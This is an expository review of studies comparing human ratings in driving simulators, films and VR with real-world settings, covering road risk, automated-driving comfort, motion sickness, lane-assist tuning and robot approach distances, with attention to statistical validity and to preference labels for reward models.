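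The average rating was 3.44 on the road and 4.03 in the simulator, a difference that Charlton and colleagues report as not significant (p = .26). But their test treated the two sets of 13 averages as if they came from unrelated places. Comparing the two ratings for each place, which the published figures allow, gives a p-value just above .05, so people may well have seen more danger in the simulator. Their average ratings also varied more from place to place in the simulator, with a standard deviation of 1.58 compared with 0.97 on the road. The simulator therefore largely preserved the order of the places but seems to have exaggerated the differences between them.

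Within five days, the drivers returned to watch film of their own drives and could revise their ratings. The average rating barely changed, from 3.44 to 3.41. Because the drivers were deciding whether to change an answer they had already given, some of this agreement may come from memory or reluctance to change their minds rather than from transfer.

In *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads*, Starkey and Charlton (2020) tried to separate the effect of watching a film from the effect of not being in control. Thirteen people drove the route, 10 rode as passengers while a research assistant drove, and 14 watched clips filmed during the passengers' drives. The study used the same route and car as the earlier one, and possibly some of the same drivers, so the two should not count as fully independent.

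Viewers gave the highest ratings and drivers the lowest. The gap varied by place (p = .001 for the interaction) and was significant at only four of the 13, all straight roads with good visibility. Drivers and passengers both rated these four as less dangerous than the other nine, but the viewers' ratings did not differ significantly between the two sets. This suggests that the film lacked relative validity, because it did not convey how much safer the easy roads felt. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, since the researchers picked out the four places because the groups differed there.

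In 2014 the simulator seemed to exaggerate differences between places, and here a film seemed to reduce them. Engineers therefore could not apply a correction worked out for one set-up to another.

Across the whole route, the passengers' ratings did not differ significantly from the viewers' (p = .70) and were higher than the drivers', though not quite significantly (p = .075). This fits the idea that lack of control raises perceived risk more than watching a film does. Passengers are also a better comparison than drivers for someone judging a self-driving car, who isn't driving either. But with only ten passengers, the study could have missed a real difference, and at one of the four easy places the viewers' ratings were significantly higher than the passengers'.

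Differences in the wording of the question may also have contributed. The researchers asked drivers how safe or unsafe they felt as the driver, but asked viewers how risky they felt the road was. A driver who feels safe may still think the road is risky.

### Speed as a sign of perceived risk

Drivers' speed also reflects how much danger they perceive. Starkey and Charlton cite earlier work in which people drove more slowly on roads they rated as riskier. If a simulated road feels less dangerous than the real one, people should drive faster on it, especially where no bend forces them to slow down.

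*Driving simulator for speed research on two-lane rural roads* (Bella, 2008) compared speeds recorded at eleven sites on a road near Rome with those of forty people driving a copy of the road in a fixed-base simulator. Speeds did not differ significantly at nine of the sites. At the other two, which were the least demanding to drive, people drove significantly faster in the simulator, averaging 94 km/h or more. Bella attributes this to a difference in perceived risk.

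*Validation of a driving simulator for speed research on two-lane rural roads* (Higuera de Frutos, Sáez Torner and Castro Malpica, 2023) reports that the gaps between simulated and real speeds in Bella's study ranged from about 1 to 12 km/h. It also describes two later studies with similar results. In one, the gap grew as speeds rose. In the other, below 90 km/h, average speeds matched well, but above that they were higher in the simulator.

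Perceived risk is a plausible explanation, but speed alone cannot confirm it. A fixed-base simulator does not reproduce the forces of acceleration, and a driver who cannot feel the car's speed may go too fast without feeling any safer. Drivers may also be just as alarmed but act on it less because they know a crash will not hurt them.

Higuera de Frutos and colleagues measured the speeds of 939 cars at six curves on a road near Madrid and analysed 32 people driving the same curves in a simulator. Their comparison shows how averages can hide differences between people. The table averages the results over the six curves.

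| | Road | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Speed that 15% of drivers stayed below | 77.8 km/h | 72.9 km/h |
| Median speed | 89.8 km/h | 90.5 km/h |
| Speed that 85% of drivers stayed below | 105.3 km/h | 113.3 km/h |

The median speeds differed by less than 1 km/h, but in the simulator the slower drivers were slower and the faster drivers were faster. Speeds varied significantly more between drivers in the simulator at five of the six curves.

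The results on speed and on ratings seem to conflict. On easy roads, Bella's drivers went faster in the simulator, as if they perceived less danger, while Starkey and Charlton's film viewers perceived more danger than drivers on the road did. Control could explain both. Drivers in a simulator control the car and can't be injured, while film viewers depend on a driver they can't influence. Starkey and Charlton describe an earlier experiment in which people watching driving footage chose higher speeds when they imagined themselves as the driver than as a passenger.

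Comments from people who have tried both settings support the idea that low stakes reduce anxiety. In *Portobello* (2024), a paper on extending driving simulation to real roads, participants compared an indoor simulator with one on an actual street. Several felt more at ease indoors. One explained that there were real people on the street, while indoors "any mistake I make does not have as much weight". These individual remarks do not show how common the feeling was.

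### Comparing drivers one by one

Studies of driving skill have compared the same people in both settings, which the 1979 study could not do. In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, Groeger and Murphy (2020) had thirty experienced drivers take a road test with a professional assessor and also drive two simulators, one built around a full-sized car and the other on a desk. People who did well in one simulator tended to do well in the other (correlation 0.63), but their overall simulator scores had almost no relationship with the number of errors they made on the road (correlations of 0.05 for the desktop simulator and 0.11 for the full-sized one).

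The difference in measures may explain much of this. The simulators recorded measures such as reaction times and steering, while the assessor counted faults such as poor use of mirrors. Thirty people is also a small sample for estimating a correlation, and the true correlation for the full-sized simulator could be as high as about 0.45. Groeger and Murphy argue that the situations and measures have to match closely before researchers can expect validity.

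Agreement was better in *EEG-Based Neurocognitive Metrics May Predict Simulated and On-Road Driving Performance*, a study of 47 older drivers that used only two categories in each setting. About 73 per cent of the drivers who were safe on the road performed well in the simulator, and about 71 per cent of the unsafe ones performed poorly. The simulator results were better than chance but misclassified more than a quarter of the drivers.

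## Comfort of a self-driving car on a track and in two simulators

People can judge the danger of a road largely by eye, but the comfort of a self-driving car depends much more on what the body feels, such as a sideways tug when the car changes lane or a jolt when it brakes. A film cannot reproduce these forces, and a moving simulator reproduces only some of them.

In an experiment published in 2017, researchers at Daimler and two German universities tested whether comfort ratings remain accurate despite this loss. Twenty-eight people rode in a self-driving car on a test track, and 44 took a simulated ride in Daimler's moving simulator, which the researchers set up in two ways. The set-up that copied the sideways forces of a lane change at full strength produced less accurate comfort ratings than the other.

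### Why a simulator cannot copy a car's motion

People do not feel steady speed, only changes in it. A simulator that reproduces braking or cornering therefore has to accelerate the cabin, and an accelerating cabin soon runs out of room. Bos, Nooij and Souman (2021), in *(Im)possibilities of studying carsickness in a driving simulator*, worked out how soon. Suppose the cabin starts from rest, speeds up smoothly and slows to a stop again, so that its acceleration traces one full wave. If the peak acceleration is a, and f is the number of such waves per second, the cabin travels

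distance = a / (2πf²).

Doubling the length of the manoeuvre therefore quadruples the distance.

| Time to speed up and stop again | Peak of 1 m/s² | Peak of 2 m/s² | Peak of 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 1 m | 2 m | 4 m |
| 5 seconds | 4 m | 8 m | 16 m |
| 10 seconds | 16 m | 32 m | 64 m |

Most moving simulators stand on six extending legs and can travel a metre or two at most. Even Daimler's 12.5-metre rail is too short for many of the entries in the table.

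Engineers work around this in several ways. Motion scaling multiplies every acceleration by a fixed fraction, so a factor of 50 per cent halves both the force and the distance. A washout filter lets quick changes through but fades out slow ones, while the cabin slowly returns to the middle of its range. The passenger may feel this return as a push in the wrong direction.

Engineers can also tilt the cabin backwards, so that gravity presses the passenger into the seat as if the car were speeding up. Imitating 2 m/s² takes a tilt of about 12 degrees. Engineers generally limit the rotation to two or three degrees per second so that people don't notice it. The full tilt therefore takes at least four seconds, and a lane change may be over by then.

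### Six lane changes and six decelerations

On the track, a Mercedes accelerated to 50 km/h by itself. It then either changed lane to avoid a stationary car or slowed down behind one travelling at 10 km/h. Each passenger experienced six versions of each manoeuvre. The lane changes differed in peak sideways acceleration (from 0.43 to 2.68 m/s²), how early the peak came and how strongly the car swung back. The decelerations differed in how abruptly the braking began and how much time the car had left at that point.

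After each manoeuvre, passengers rated how well it matched the comfortable automated driving they would want, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (exactly this way). The researchers had based all the versions on driving that people in an earlier experiment found comfortable, so the results provide little evidence about harsh or frightening driving.

In the simulator, the car faced across the rail for 22 passengers, which left enough room to reproduce a lane change at full strength. For the other 22, it faced along the rail, which suits braking better.

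| | Car across the rail | Car along the rail |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways acceleration reproduced | 100% | 50% |
| Forward and backward acceleration reproduced | about 17% | 60% |

The researchers fed the accelerations recorded on the track straight into the motion system, so everyone experienced the same drives. But a washout filter weakened the slow parts of the motion, so even the 100 per cent setting did not reproduce the track motion exactly.

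They then compared each set-up with the track. In the table below, the overall difference is the main effect of setting, and the effect size is the interaction's share of the variation after excluding variation explained by the other effects.

| Compared with the track | Overall difference | Interaction | Effect size of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the rail, lane changes | F = 8.52, p = .005 | F = 9.70, p < .0001 | .17 |
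| Across the rail, decelerations | F = 4.07, p = .05 | F = 2.36, p = .05 | .05 |
| Along the rail, lane changes | F = 1.93, p = .17 | F = 1.73, p = .16 | .03 |
| Along the rail, decelerations | F = 0.66, p = .42 | F = 1.39, p = .24 | .03 |

With the car across the rail, lane changes clearly failed the test of relative validity, and people found them less comfortable overall. Neither manoeuvre differed significantly from the track when the car was along the rail.

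Most of the failure came from peak sideways acceleration, which was also the best predictor of comfort in lane changes. On the track, comfort fell gently as the peak rose. In the simulator, with the car across the rail, even a small increase cut comfort sharply. No other feature of the manoeuvres had a significantly different effect in the simulator than on the track.

If passengers simply choose the gentler of two lane changes, this exaggeration doesn't necessarily change their preference labels. It matters when gentleness competes with something else, such as getting past an obstacle quickly. An engineer who relied on the full-strength set-up would probably make the car drive too cautiously.

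### Why half-strength motion might feel right

Other researchers have also found that people in simulators prefer reduced motion. *Motion scaling for high-performance driving simulators* (2013) reports that 65 people who drove slaloms in three advanced simulators preferred scaling factors between 40 and 75 per cent. *Motion Cueing in BMW's Driving Simulation Center* (Kolff, Jacumet and colleagues, 2024) reports that people found a slalom with full sideways motion too strong and preferred factors of up to 80 per cent. These are preferences within simulators, though, and the Daimler researchers say theirs was the first study to check two settings against a real car.

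They think the most likely explanation is that people underestimate speed in virtual scenes. A passenger who underestimates the car's speed will expect a weaker push in a lane change, so the actual push feels excessive. They describe this idea as speculative, and they did not test it or ask the passengers to estimate the car's speed.

There is good evidence that drivers misjudge speed in simulators, although the size of the error depends on the display. In *Impact of the geometric field of view on drivers' speed perception*, drivers underestimated their speed much more with a 60-degree view of the virtual scene than with a 135-degree one. In another comparison, drivers trying to match a target speed overshot it by 9 per cent in a simulator and by 4 per cent on a test track.

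An error of that size looks too small to explain the Daimler result. When a car follows a given path, its sideways acceleration grows with the square of its speed, so someone who perceives 95 per cent of the true speed should expect about 90 per cent of the true sideways acceleration. To expect only half of it because of misjudged speed alone, a passenger would have to make a much larger error and perceive 50 km/h as about 35 km/h. People in the Daimler simulator may have done so.

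People may also misjudge visual movement more generally. In Bos, Reuten and colleagues' *Personal visual-vestibular coherence and simulator sickness* (2025), volunteers rode back and forth on a sled while a headset showed them a street. They adjusted the size of the visual movement until it seemed to match the movement they felt. In an earlier experiment of this kind, people set the visual movement to about twice the physical movement on average, a scaling factor of 50 per cent.

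But among the 21 people Bos and colleagues analysed, the preferred ratio for the shorter of two sled movements ranged from 0.6 to 5.6. Their settings depended heavily on where the adjustment started, so some of this spread is probably noise. Even so, a scaling factor that works for the average passenger may be wrong for many individuals.

The Daimler set-ups differed in more than sideways scaling. With the car across the rail, passengers felt all of the sideways force but only a sixth of the braking force. Kolff and colleagues report that people at BMW often disliked such unequal scaling, and that strong motion amplifies flaws in the simulation. The unequal scaling or the amplified flaws could have made the full-strength lane changes uncomfortable.

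A later BMW experiment makes unequal scaling a less likely cause. Kolff, Himmels and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of motion mismatches on ratings of motion incongruence and simulator sickness*, took 52 people through the same recorded city drive twelve times, distorting the motion in a different way each time. Unequal scaling had no significant effect. Motion in the wrong direction made people sickest, followed by missing motion and then motion that was too weak. If comfort follows the same pattern, a simulator that pushes people weakly but in the right direction may be better than one that pushes them at full strength and then in the wrong direction.

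Separating these explanations would require an experiment that varies only the sideways scaling, in several steps, and asks passengers to estimate their speed. The Daimler researchers recommend factors of roughly 50 to 60 per cent, but they tested only one set-up in that range.

### How strong the evidence for a match is

The Daimler researchers concluded that the set-up along the rail had absolute as well as relative validity. But they based this conclusion on non-significant results in small groups and did not set an equivalence margin in advance.

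With 28 people on the track and 22 in the simulator, an ordinary test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between the groups of about 0.8 standard deviations. Judging by the published figures for lane changes, the two groups differed by about 0.4 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.2 in the opposite direction to nearly 1. If passengers' average ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the simulator could have been off by almost a point on the seven-point scale.

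The contrast between the set-ups is also much weaker for decelerations than for lane changes. The interaction had similar effect sizes across the rail (.05) and along it (.03), but only the first was at the edge of significance. The researchers note that it would not be significant after a correction for multiple tests. Elsewhere they rightly decline to apply such a correction, because it would make it too easy for a simulator to pass.

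People gave mostly high ratings, so the researchers squared them before the analysis to make them less lopsided. Squaring makes the gap between 6 and 7 count for more than the gap between 2 and 3, which can affect whether the gaps between conditions match. The lane-change failure is probably large enough to appear without squaring, but the researchers do not report an analysis of the original scores.

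The researchers considered it impractical to test the same people in both settings, so they could not check whether individual passengers preferred the same lane change in each.

In the *Portobello* experiment, 32 people each sat in the passenger seat of a laboratory simulator and of a real car on a New York street. Half started in the simulator and half in the car. In the real car, they wore a headset that added virtual pedestrians to their view. The car stopped at crossings and prompted them to say when it was safe to continue.

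| Average rating from 1 to 5 | Laboratory | Real car |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.58 | 4.16 |
| Vehicle's performance | 3.42 | 4.35 |
| Anxiety | 1.32 | 1.45 |
| Trust | 3.52 | 3.71 |

People felt safer in the laboratory but thought the car drove much better on the street. Several found the simulated car jerky and said it stopped abruptly. The laboratory ratings were too high for perceived safety and too low for driving quality, so a single correction could not fix both.

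The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference between the settings with how well they fit no difference. The data were about three times as likely if anxiety and trust did not differ between the settings as if they did, which is moderate evidence of similarity.

The performance ratings are harder to interpret because a researcher drove the real car from behind a divider, and the participants knew it. They may simply have noticed that the human drove more smoothly than the simulated automation. One participant admitted that, when rating trust, they forgot to pretend a computer was driving. The Daimler experiment avoided this problem by using a car that drove itself and replaying its motion in the simulator.

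### Motion sickness

The researchers' conclusion that simulators can be useful for studying comfort covers only brief manoeuvres, such as lane changes that take a few seconds. The Daimler passengers had a break of at least a minute between manoeuvres and reported little sickness, so the researchers did not analyse it. By the end of a half-hour commute, a passenger's comfort may depend mostly on whether they feel sick.

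Bos and colleagues challenge that conclusion for longer rides. According to the leading theory, people get motion sick when the movement they sense conflicts with the movement their brain expects. In a stationary simulator, people see movement that their balance organs don't detect, a conflict that doesn't occur in a real car. People may feel sick in both, but for different reasons. A blindfolded passenger can get carsick on a real road but will most likely feel fine in a stationary simulator.

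Moving simulators can't travel far enough to reproduce the movements most likely to make passengers sick. People are most sensitive to slow back-and-forth motion, with one cycle about every six seconds, and slow motion needs the most room. Bos and colleagues conclude that researchers can study carsickness in a simulator only if it reproduces the car's true motion and shows no artificial view through the windows.

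Simulators can make people feel ill without such a view. *Moving base driving simulators potential carsickness research* describes 16 blindfolded people who swayed from side to side for 15 minutes. Their sickness averaged about 2 on an 11-point scale. Determining whether a simulator produces as much sickness as a car requires a direct comparison.

*Validation of a moving base driving simulator for motion sickness research* (Talsma, Hassanain and colleagues, 2023) compared motion sickness in a real car and a simulator by testing the same 25 people in both, usually about two weeks apart. They solved Sudoku puzzles as passengers while the car alternated between calm driving and deliberately unpleasant weaving and braking. Every 30 seconds they rated their sickness from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting). The researchers ended the ride for anyone who reached 7.

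Sickness averaged 3.43 in the car and 1.33 in the simulator. Of the 24 people with complete ratings, 14 stopped early in the car and none did in the simulator. When someone stopped, the researchers counted a 7 for the rest of the ride, so the true gap might have been larger.

The simulator's scaling factors were 70 per cent for forward and backward motion and 50 per cent for sideways motion, close to those that worked in the Daimler experiment. But the simulator reproduced a much smaller share of slow motion. The driver used a metronome to weave or brake about once every five seconds, near the rhythm that makes people sickest. The filter settings that Talsma and colleagues report would have left only about 7 per cent of the motion at that rhythm. Settings that work for a brisk lane change can therefore remove most of the motion that makes a longer ride unpleasant.

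The simulator was better at showing who gets sick. People's average scores in the two settings correlated at 0.57. By the same conversion as for the road rankings, the simulator would correctly pick which of two passengers gets sick more easily about 69 per cent of the time. In *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness*, Irmak, de Winkel and Happee found a link even between sickness in a headset and sickness in a car. People who get sick easily in one setting seem to get sick easily in many others, even if the causes differ.

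Talsma and colleagues conclude that their simulator had relative validity, but they use the term loosely to mean that the results were correlated even though their sizes differed. Unpleasant driving raised sickness significantly faster in the car than in the simulator, while calm driving had almost the same effect in both. The difference between driving styles, which an engineer would want to measure, was therefore smaller in the simulator. The researchers also claim absolute validity for the time people took to reach each level of sickness. That claim is weak, because the difference between the car and the simulator was significant (p = .029) before they corrected for multiple tests.

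Talsma and colleagues suggest that a conversion factor might translate simulator scores into car scores. Dividing the average car score by the average simulator score gives about 2.6, but some people felt ill only in the car, and multiplying their simulator score of zero by 2.6 still gives zero. The factor would also change with the simulator and its filter, as they acknowledge.

*Does the testing environment matter?* (Papaioannou and Shyrokau, 2026) compared motion sickness on a road, on a test track and in a simulator with only 67 centimetres of travel. Twenty-eight people watched sports videos during a simulated ride of up to 25 minutes. A separate group of 47 took the ride on both the road and the track. Average sickness peaked at 2.74 on the road, 2.34 on the track and 1.07 in the simulator. The simulator's physical motion scored nine to ten times lower on a standard measure of how sickening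 motion is, so reported sickness fell much less than that score did.

Sickness in the simulator did not differ significantly from sickness on the track until the 13th minute, or from sickness on the road until the 14th. Talsma and colleagues also found similar scores for about the first five minutes. In a short trial, a simulator could therefore seem to reproduce comfort well simply because nobody has had time to feel sick. If passengers label their preferences after clips lasting a few seconds, a reward model trained on those labels cannot learn which driving style would make them ill by the end of the journey.

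## Professional drivers rating driver assistance in a car and a simulator

In *Assessing the Effectiveness of a Dynamic Driving Simulator for ADAS Development*, Wei, Becker and colleagues (2025) had 22 professional drivers rate two driver-assistance systems in a car on a proving ground and then in a moving simulator. The drivers gave overall ratings and judged about 20 specific features. The Daimler experiment could not show whether individual passengers would have given the same comfort rating in both settings, or what they based it on, and this study comes closer to showing both. The drivers' overall ratings were similar in the two settings, but the features associated with a good rating were partly different.

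### Two steering systems and a two-sided scale

The lane-departure system steers only near the lane markings, to stop the car from drifting out of its lane, while the lane-keeping system steers continuously to hold the car in the middle. Carmakers still rely on professional test drivers to tune these systems in late prototypes, which is slow and expensive, and customers often dislike the result. Wei and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which only 19.3 per cent of respondents felt safe using such systems.

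The simulator ran the same control software as the car and contained a real steering system, with a motor supplying the forces that would normally come from the wheels. To test the lane-departure system, the drivers let the car drift towards the lane marking at 90 km/h and also changed lanes against the system's resistance. For the lane-keeping system, they let the car steer itself along a straight road at 100 km/h. They tried each system five times before rating it.

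Most of the questionnaire came from an earlier experiment in a stationary simulator, which Wei, Becker and colleagues (2024) describe in *Investigation of the Suitability of a Static Driving Simulator*. Ratings ran from 1 (unacceptable) to 10 (perfect), and drivers could add a minus sign to show the direction of a fault. For the strength of an intervention, 1 meant much too weak and −1 much too strong. The researchers converted these ratings to a single scale from 1 to 19 with the ideal at 10, so −7 became 13.

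On a scale like this, even a constant offset leads to the wrong setting. If every intervention feels slightly weaker in the simulator than in the car, an engineer who increases the strength until drivers in the simulator give it a 10 will end up with a system that feels too strong on the road. Tuning to an ideal point therefore requires absolute validity, as does judging acceptability against a threshold.

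Wei and colleagues compared the two settings with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the drivers' changes in rating between the car and the simulator by size, ignoring direction. If the increases have much more or much less than their share of the high ranks, ratings probably differ between the settings. The researchers counted a difference as significant at p < .1 instead of the usual .05, which made differences easier to find and was therefore a stricter test of the simulator.

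### Similar overall ratings

When the researchers pooled all the ratings, those given in the car and in the simulator did not differ significantly (p = .17). The effect size was 0.06, below the 0.1 that counts as small. The drivers also gave each system overall ratings for interaction with the driver, perceived safety and functional performance, and none of these six ratings differed significantly between the car and the simulator. Wei and colleagues concluded that the simulator had absolute validity for all three aspects.

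The pooled result only weakly supports this. The published p-value and effect size imply about 577 pairs of ratings, which mix judgments of strength, smoothness, position and other qualities. If the simulator makes interventions feel weaker but the system feel more repeatable, some of the converted ratings will be too low and others too high. These errors can cancel, so that the pooled test shows no difference.

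The separate tests avoid this problem, but 22 drivers are too few to detect a moderate difference reliably. With a sample this small, an effect size has to reach about 0.35 to be significant even at the .1 level. For functional performance, the effect sizes were 0.23 for the lane-departure system and 0.32 for the lane-keeping system. The second corresponds to a p-value of about .13, slightly above the .1 cutoff.

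Wei and colleagues acknowledge that these effects could matter in practice and that the small sample limits what the tests could detect. They still accept absolute validity, partly because the ratings were not unusually scattered in either setting. This makes it less likely that noise hid a difference, but it does not make up for the small number of drivers.

### Weaker and more repeatable interventions

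Three features did differ significantly. In the simulator, the lane-departure system's interventions felt weaker and were easier to override, and the lane-keeping system seemed to respond more consistently in similar situations.

The researchers tested about 27 ratings, so at the .1 level they should expect two or three significant differences by chance. But the differences they found are physically plausible, because the simulator reduced sideways motion to 75 per cent and filtered out slow movements, which could make a steering correction feel milder. Drivers also tended to report less sideways jerk in the simulator with both systems, though not significantly. The steering itself could also have contributed, since *Steering Feedback in Dynamic Driving Simulators* (2024) reports that people's ratings of steering depend on the frequencies present in both the wheel's torque and the vehicle's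 motion.

Errors in how a simulator conveys the strength of the assistance and the ease of overriding it matter. Deylen's *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems* lists abrupt steering and a high override force among the features that give drivers a poor experience. A simulator that makes both seem milder could hide the complaints customers are most likely to have.

The difference in repeatability probably has a simpler cause. Six drivers said the lane-keeping system in the real car behaved differently on the left and right sides of the lane. Wei and colleagues suggest this was because the real road sloped slightly to one side, whereas the simulated road was flat. On a sloping road the car tends to drift downhill, so the system has to work harder in one direction. The drivers disagreed about which side was stronger, but they had been free to test in both directions along the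 road, which would explain this.

If this is right, the drivers may have judged both roads accurately, and the mistake was in the simulated road. Watts and Quimby's film had a similar problem because it happened to show a pedestrian about to cross. Adding the slope should fix the simulation, but engineers have to know that a detail matters before they can add it.

Wei and colleagues claim relative validity for the three features that differed, because drivers who gave higher ratings in the car also tended to give higher ratings in the simulator. This suggests that individual drivers' standards carry over. But relative validity in the sense used here concerns differences between conditions, and each driver tried only one version of each system. We therefore can't tell from these ratings whether a gentler version would have been rated higher or lower by the same amount in both settings.

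In an earlier comparison at Volvo, expert drivers rated several real cars and simulated models of them (Gil Gomez, Andersson Eurenius and colleagues, 2017, *Validation of a Moving Base Driving Simulator for Subjective Assessments*). The simulator ratings were more accurate for handling than for steering feel. Only two of the professional drivers completed the simulator trials, so the comparison could show little more than whether ratings moved in the same direction between the car and the simulator.

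### Equal ratings for different reasons

Wei and colleagues also asked which features went with a good overall rating. They fitted straight lines that predicted each overall rating from one feature at a time, separately for the car and the simulator. Each fit gives the share of the variance in the overall rating that the feature explains.

For the lane-departure system, repeatability explained 56 per cent of the variance in perceived safety in the car and 60 per cent in the simulator. But drivers' ratings of maximum lane overshoot (how far the car goes past the marking before the system brings it back) explained 42 per cent of the variance in the simulator and none in the car.

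Functional performance also seemed to depend on different things in the car and the simulator. In the car, it correlated with how smoothly the system handed control back to the driver. In the simulator, smoothness explained only 2 per cent of the variance, and performance instead correlated with the disengagement angle, the angle between the car and the lane when the system stopped steering.

Yet overall perceived safety and performance did not differ significantly between the settings. To see how this can happen, suppose an engineer scores each version of a lane-departure system for overshoot and for roughness of handover, where higher numbers are worse. Drivers start from a rating of 10. In the car, they subtract 1.5 for each point of roughness and 0.5 for each point of overshoot. In the simulator, they subtract 0.5 for each point of roughness and 1.5 for each point of overshoot.

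| Version | Overshoot | Roughness | Rating in car | Rating in simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Average | | | 6 | 6 |

In the car, version B loses 0.5 points for overshoot and 4.5 for roughness, which leaves 5. In the simulator, it loses 1.5 for each, which leaves 7. Drivers asked to choose between B and C would therefore pick C in the car and B in the simulator. A researcher who tested only version A, or who tested all three and compared the averages, would still find perfect agreement between the car and the simulator.

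This matters more for learning from ratings than for checking a finished product. If a carmaker only wants to know whether drivers like version A, the simulator gives the right answer. But a reward model uses its learned weights to score versions that nobody has rated yet, and those scores can be wrong even if its score for A is right.

### Whether the reasons really differed

The evidence that the drivers' weights changed is only suggestive, because Wei and colleagues did not test the difference directly. They found that a feature was significant in one setting and not in the other. But two nearly identical correlations can fall on either side of the significance threshold, so researchers need a single test that compares them (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019, *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*).

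The mistake is common. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers, 2011) reviewed 513 articles from leading journals and found 157 in which researchers might have been tempted to make it. About half of those 157 articles contained the mistake.

The disengagement angle, for example, explained 17 per cent of the variance in functional performance in the car, with a p-value of .0565. Wei and colleagues used a threshold of .05 here, so they counted the relationship as absent in the car. At the .1 level they had used to compare the car with the simulator, it would have been significant in both.

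Lane overshoot is a more convincing case. The shares of 42 per cent and zero correspond to correlations of about 0.65 and 0. A standard test that treats these as coming from separate groups of 22 people gives a p-value of about .02, but this is only a rough guide because the same people drove in both settings. Lane overshoot also shows the most striking contrast among about 20 features, and with that many comparisons one would be expected to reach .05 by chance.

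A straight line could also miss a real relationship. One driver may feel unsafe because the car goes too far over the marking, while another dislikes being pulled back too early. Both would rate safety low, but their overshoot ratings would be at opposite ends of the scale, so a straight line fitted to the ratings could be flat. Wei and colleagues note that they had too few data points to look for curved relationships.

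If the weights did change, poor distance perception may be part of the reason. In their earlier experiment with the stationary simulator, Wei and colleagues had 33 people compare four versions of a lane-departure system. The versions measurably differed in how close the car came to the edge of the lane, but people's ratings of overshoot did not reliably distinguish them. The researchers suspected that people misjudged distances on the screen. Someone who cannot see clearly how far the car has gone over the line may rate the overshoot as bad because the whole manoeuvre felt unsafe. Ratings of overshoot and safety would then be linked in a simulator even if overshoot had little influence on how safe people felt. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the moving simulator had a much wider display.

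The lane-keeping results were more consistent between the car and the simulator. With one exception, every feature that significantly predicted an overall rating in one also did so in the other, and the regression lines had similar slopes. The lane-departure system acts only briefly, which gives drivers less time to work out what they like or dislike about it. Differences in how much each feature affects the overall rating may therefore be more of a problem for short, unusual events than for behaviour that people can observe for several minutes.

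These weights also describe differences between drivers. Everyone tried the same version of the system, so the 42 per cent means that drivers who were more critical of the overshoot also felt less safe. It does not measure how much safer a driver would feel if the engineer reduced the overshoot. To measure that, the same drivers would have to rate several versions, with overshoot and handover varied independently, in both the car and the simulator.

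### Fixed order and expert drivers

All 22 drivers tested the car first and the simulator second, so the carry-over that Greenwald described may have affected the comparison. For example, drivers may have remembered their ratings from the car and repeated them, which would make the car and the simulator look more alike than they are. The experiment also did not measure retest agreement.

Because the drivers had just felt the real system, they could also use that experience to interpret a weakened or missing sensation in the simulator. People in a typical simulator study do not have this advantage. At the end, more than 68 per cent said they could recognise the systems' characteristics well or very well in the simulator, a judgement they could make only because they had tried the real car.

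Professional drivers also judge differently from ordinary drivers. Of the 33 people in the stationary simulator, 16 were professionals, and their overall ratings for interaction, safety and performance distinguished the four versions, though only on the motorway. The ordinary drivers' overall ratings did not distinguish them on either road. Both groups could reliably tell the versions apart by the strength of the intervention, but not by the features that Wei and colleagues classed as matters of preference, such as how harmonious the steering felt. The versions may have been too similar in those features, or people's tastes too varied. Drivers were most consistent when they judged how strongly the system intervened, whereas a preference label records what a person likes.

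## How close people let a robot come

The professional drivers in the lane-keeping study scored how the steering felt. Researchers can measure people's comfort near a robot as a distance instead. In the stop-distance procedure, a person stands still while a robot approaches from a few metres away, and says "stop" when it has come as close as they find comfortable. The researcher then measures the gap. Psychologists developed the procedure to study personal space between people, which tends to grow when the other person seems hostile and shrink when they seem friendly.

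The measured distance is a threshold, so it needs absolute validity. If a distance measured in a VR headset is 20 cm too large, an engineer who relies on it will build a robot that stays farther away than people want.

The measured distance also depends on how quickly people react. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels another 25 cm if it stops half a second after the person feels it is too close. This error cancels out in a comparison between simulation and reality only if the delay is the same in both, and a slow headset or tracking system can lengthen the delay. Moving the robot forward in small steps largely avoids the problem.

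### People let physical robots come closer

People might keep a physical robot at a greater distance than a simulated one, since a physical robot can hit them. *Point of View* (2026), a headset study of how sociable people find a moving robot, similarly suggests that a real robot might provoke stronger responses because of its sound, its physical presence and the risk people see in it.

Li, van Almkerk and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in *Comparing Human-Robot Proxemics between Virtual Reality and the Real World* (proxemics is the study of the distances people keep). People let a physical robot come closer than a virtual one seen in a headset, and they found the virtual one more discomforting. Changing how familiar the virtual surroundings looked made little difference to the distances or to people's impressions of the robot. The effect of spatial sound, which seems to come from a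 particular place in the scene, was less clear.

Li (2018), in a thesis of the same title, identifies the robot as Pepper, a humanoid on wheels. Li recommends checking that people perceive the physical and virtual robots similarly before running an experiment in a headset. This is sensible but requires a physical robot, and engineers often use simulation because the robot hasn't been built yet.

In a small experiment with the same model of robot, people also kept the virtual robot significantly farther away than the physical one. *Personal Space for Avatar Communication in Real and Virtual Environments* (Ogi, Sheng and Kida, 2025) describes how nine graduate students stood in a corridor and stopped Pepper, which is 121 cm tall, as it moved towards them little by little from 4 metres away. In the virtual version, they wore a Meta Quest 3 headset and stopped a virtual Pepper of the same height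 in a virtual corridor of the same width. They did each version twice, in random order.

The students also had more negative impressions of the virtual characters, on scales that included safe–dangerous and friendly–unfriendly. Ogi and colleagues think these impressions led the students to keep the virtual robot farther away, and they attribute the impressions to the characters' lack of facial expression. The lack of expression is a better explanation for the virtual human than for the robot, because a physical Pepper also has a rigid plastic face.

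*Assessing Perceived Discomfort and Proxemic Behavior towards Robots* (Herzog, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023) used augmented reality instead of a fully virtual scene. Each of 32 people experienced four approaches in a balanced order: one by a physical humanoid service robot, one by an augmented-reality copy of the same size, and two by smaller copies. People again kept the full-sized copy farther away than the physical robot, but they did not report significantly more discomfort with it, which conflicts with Li's result.

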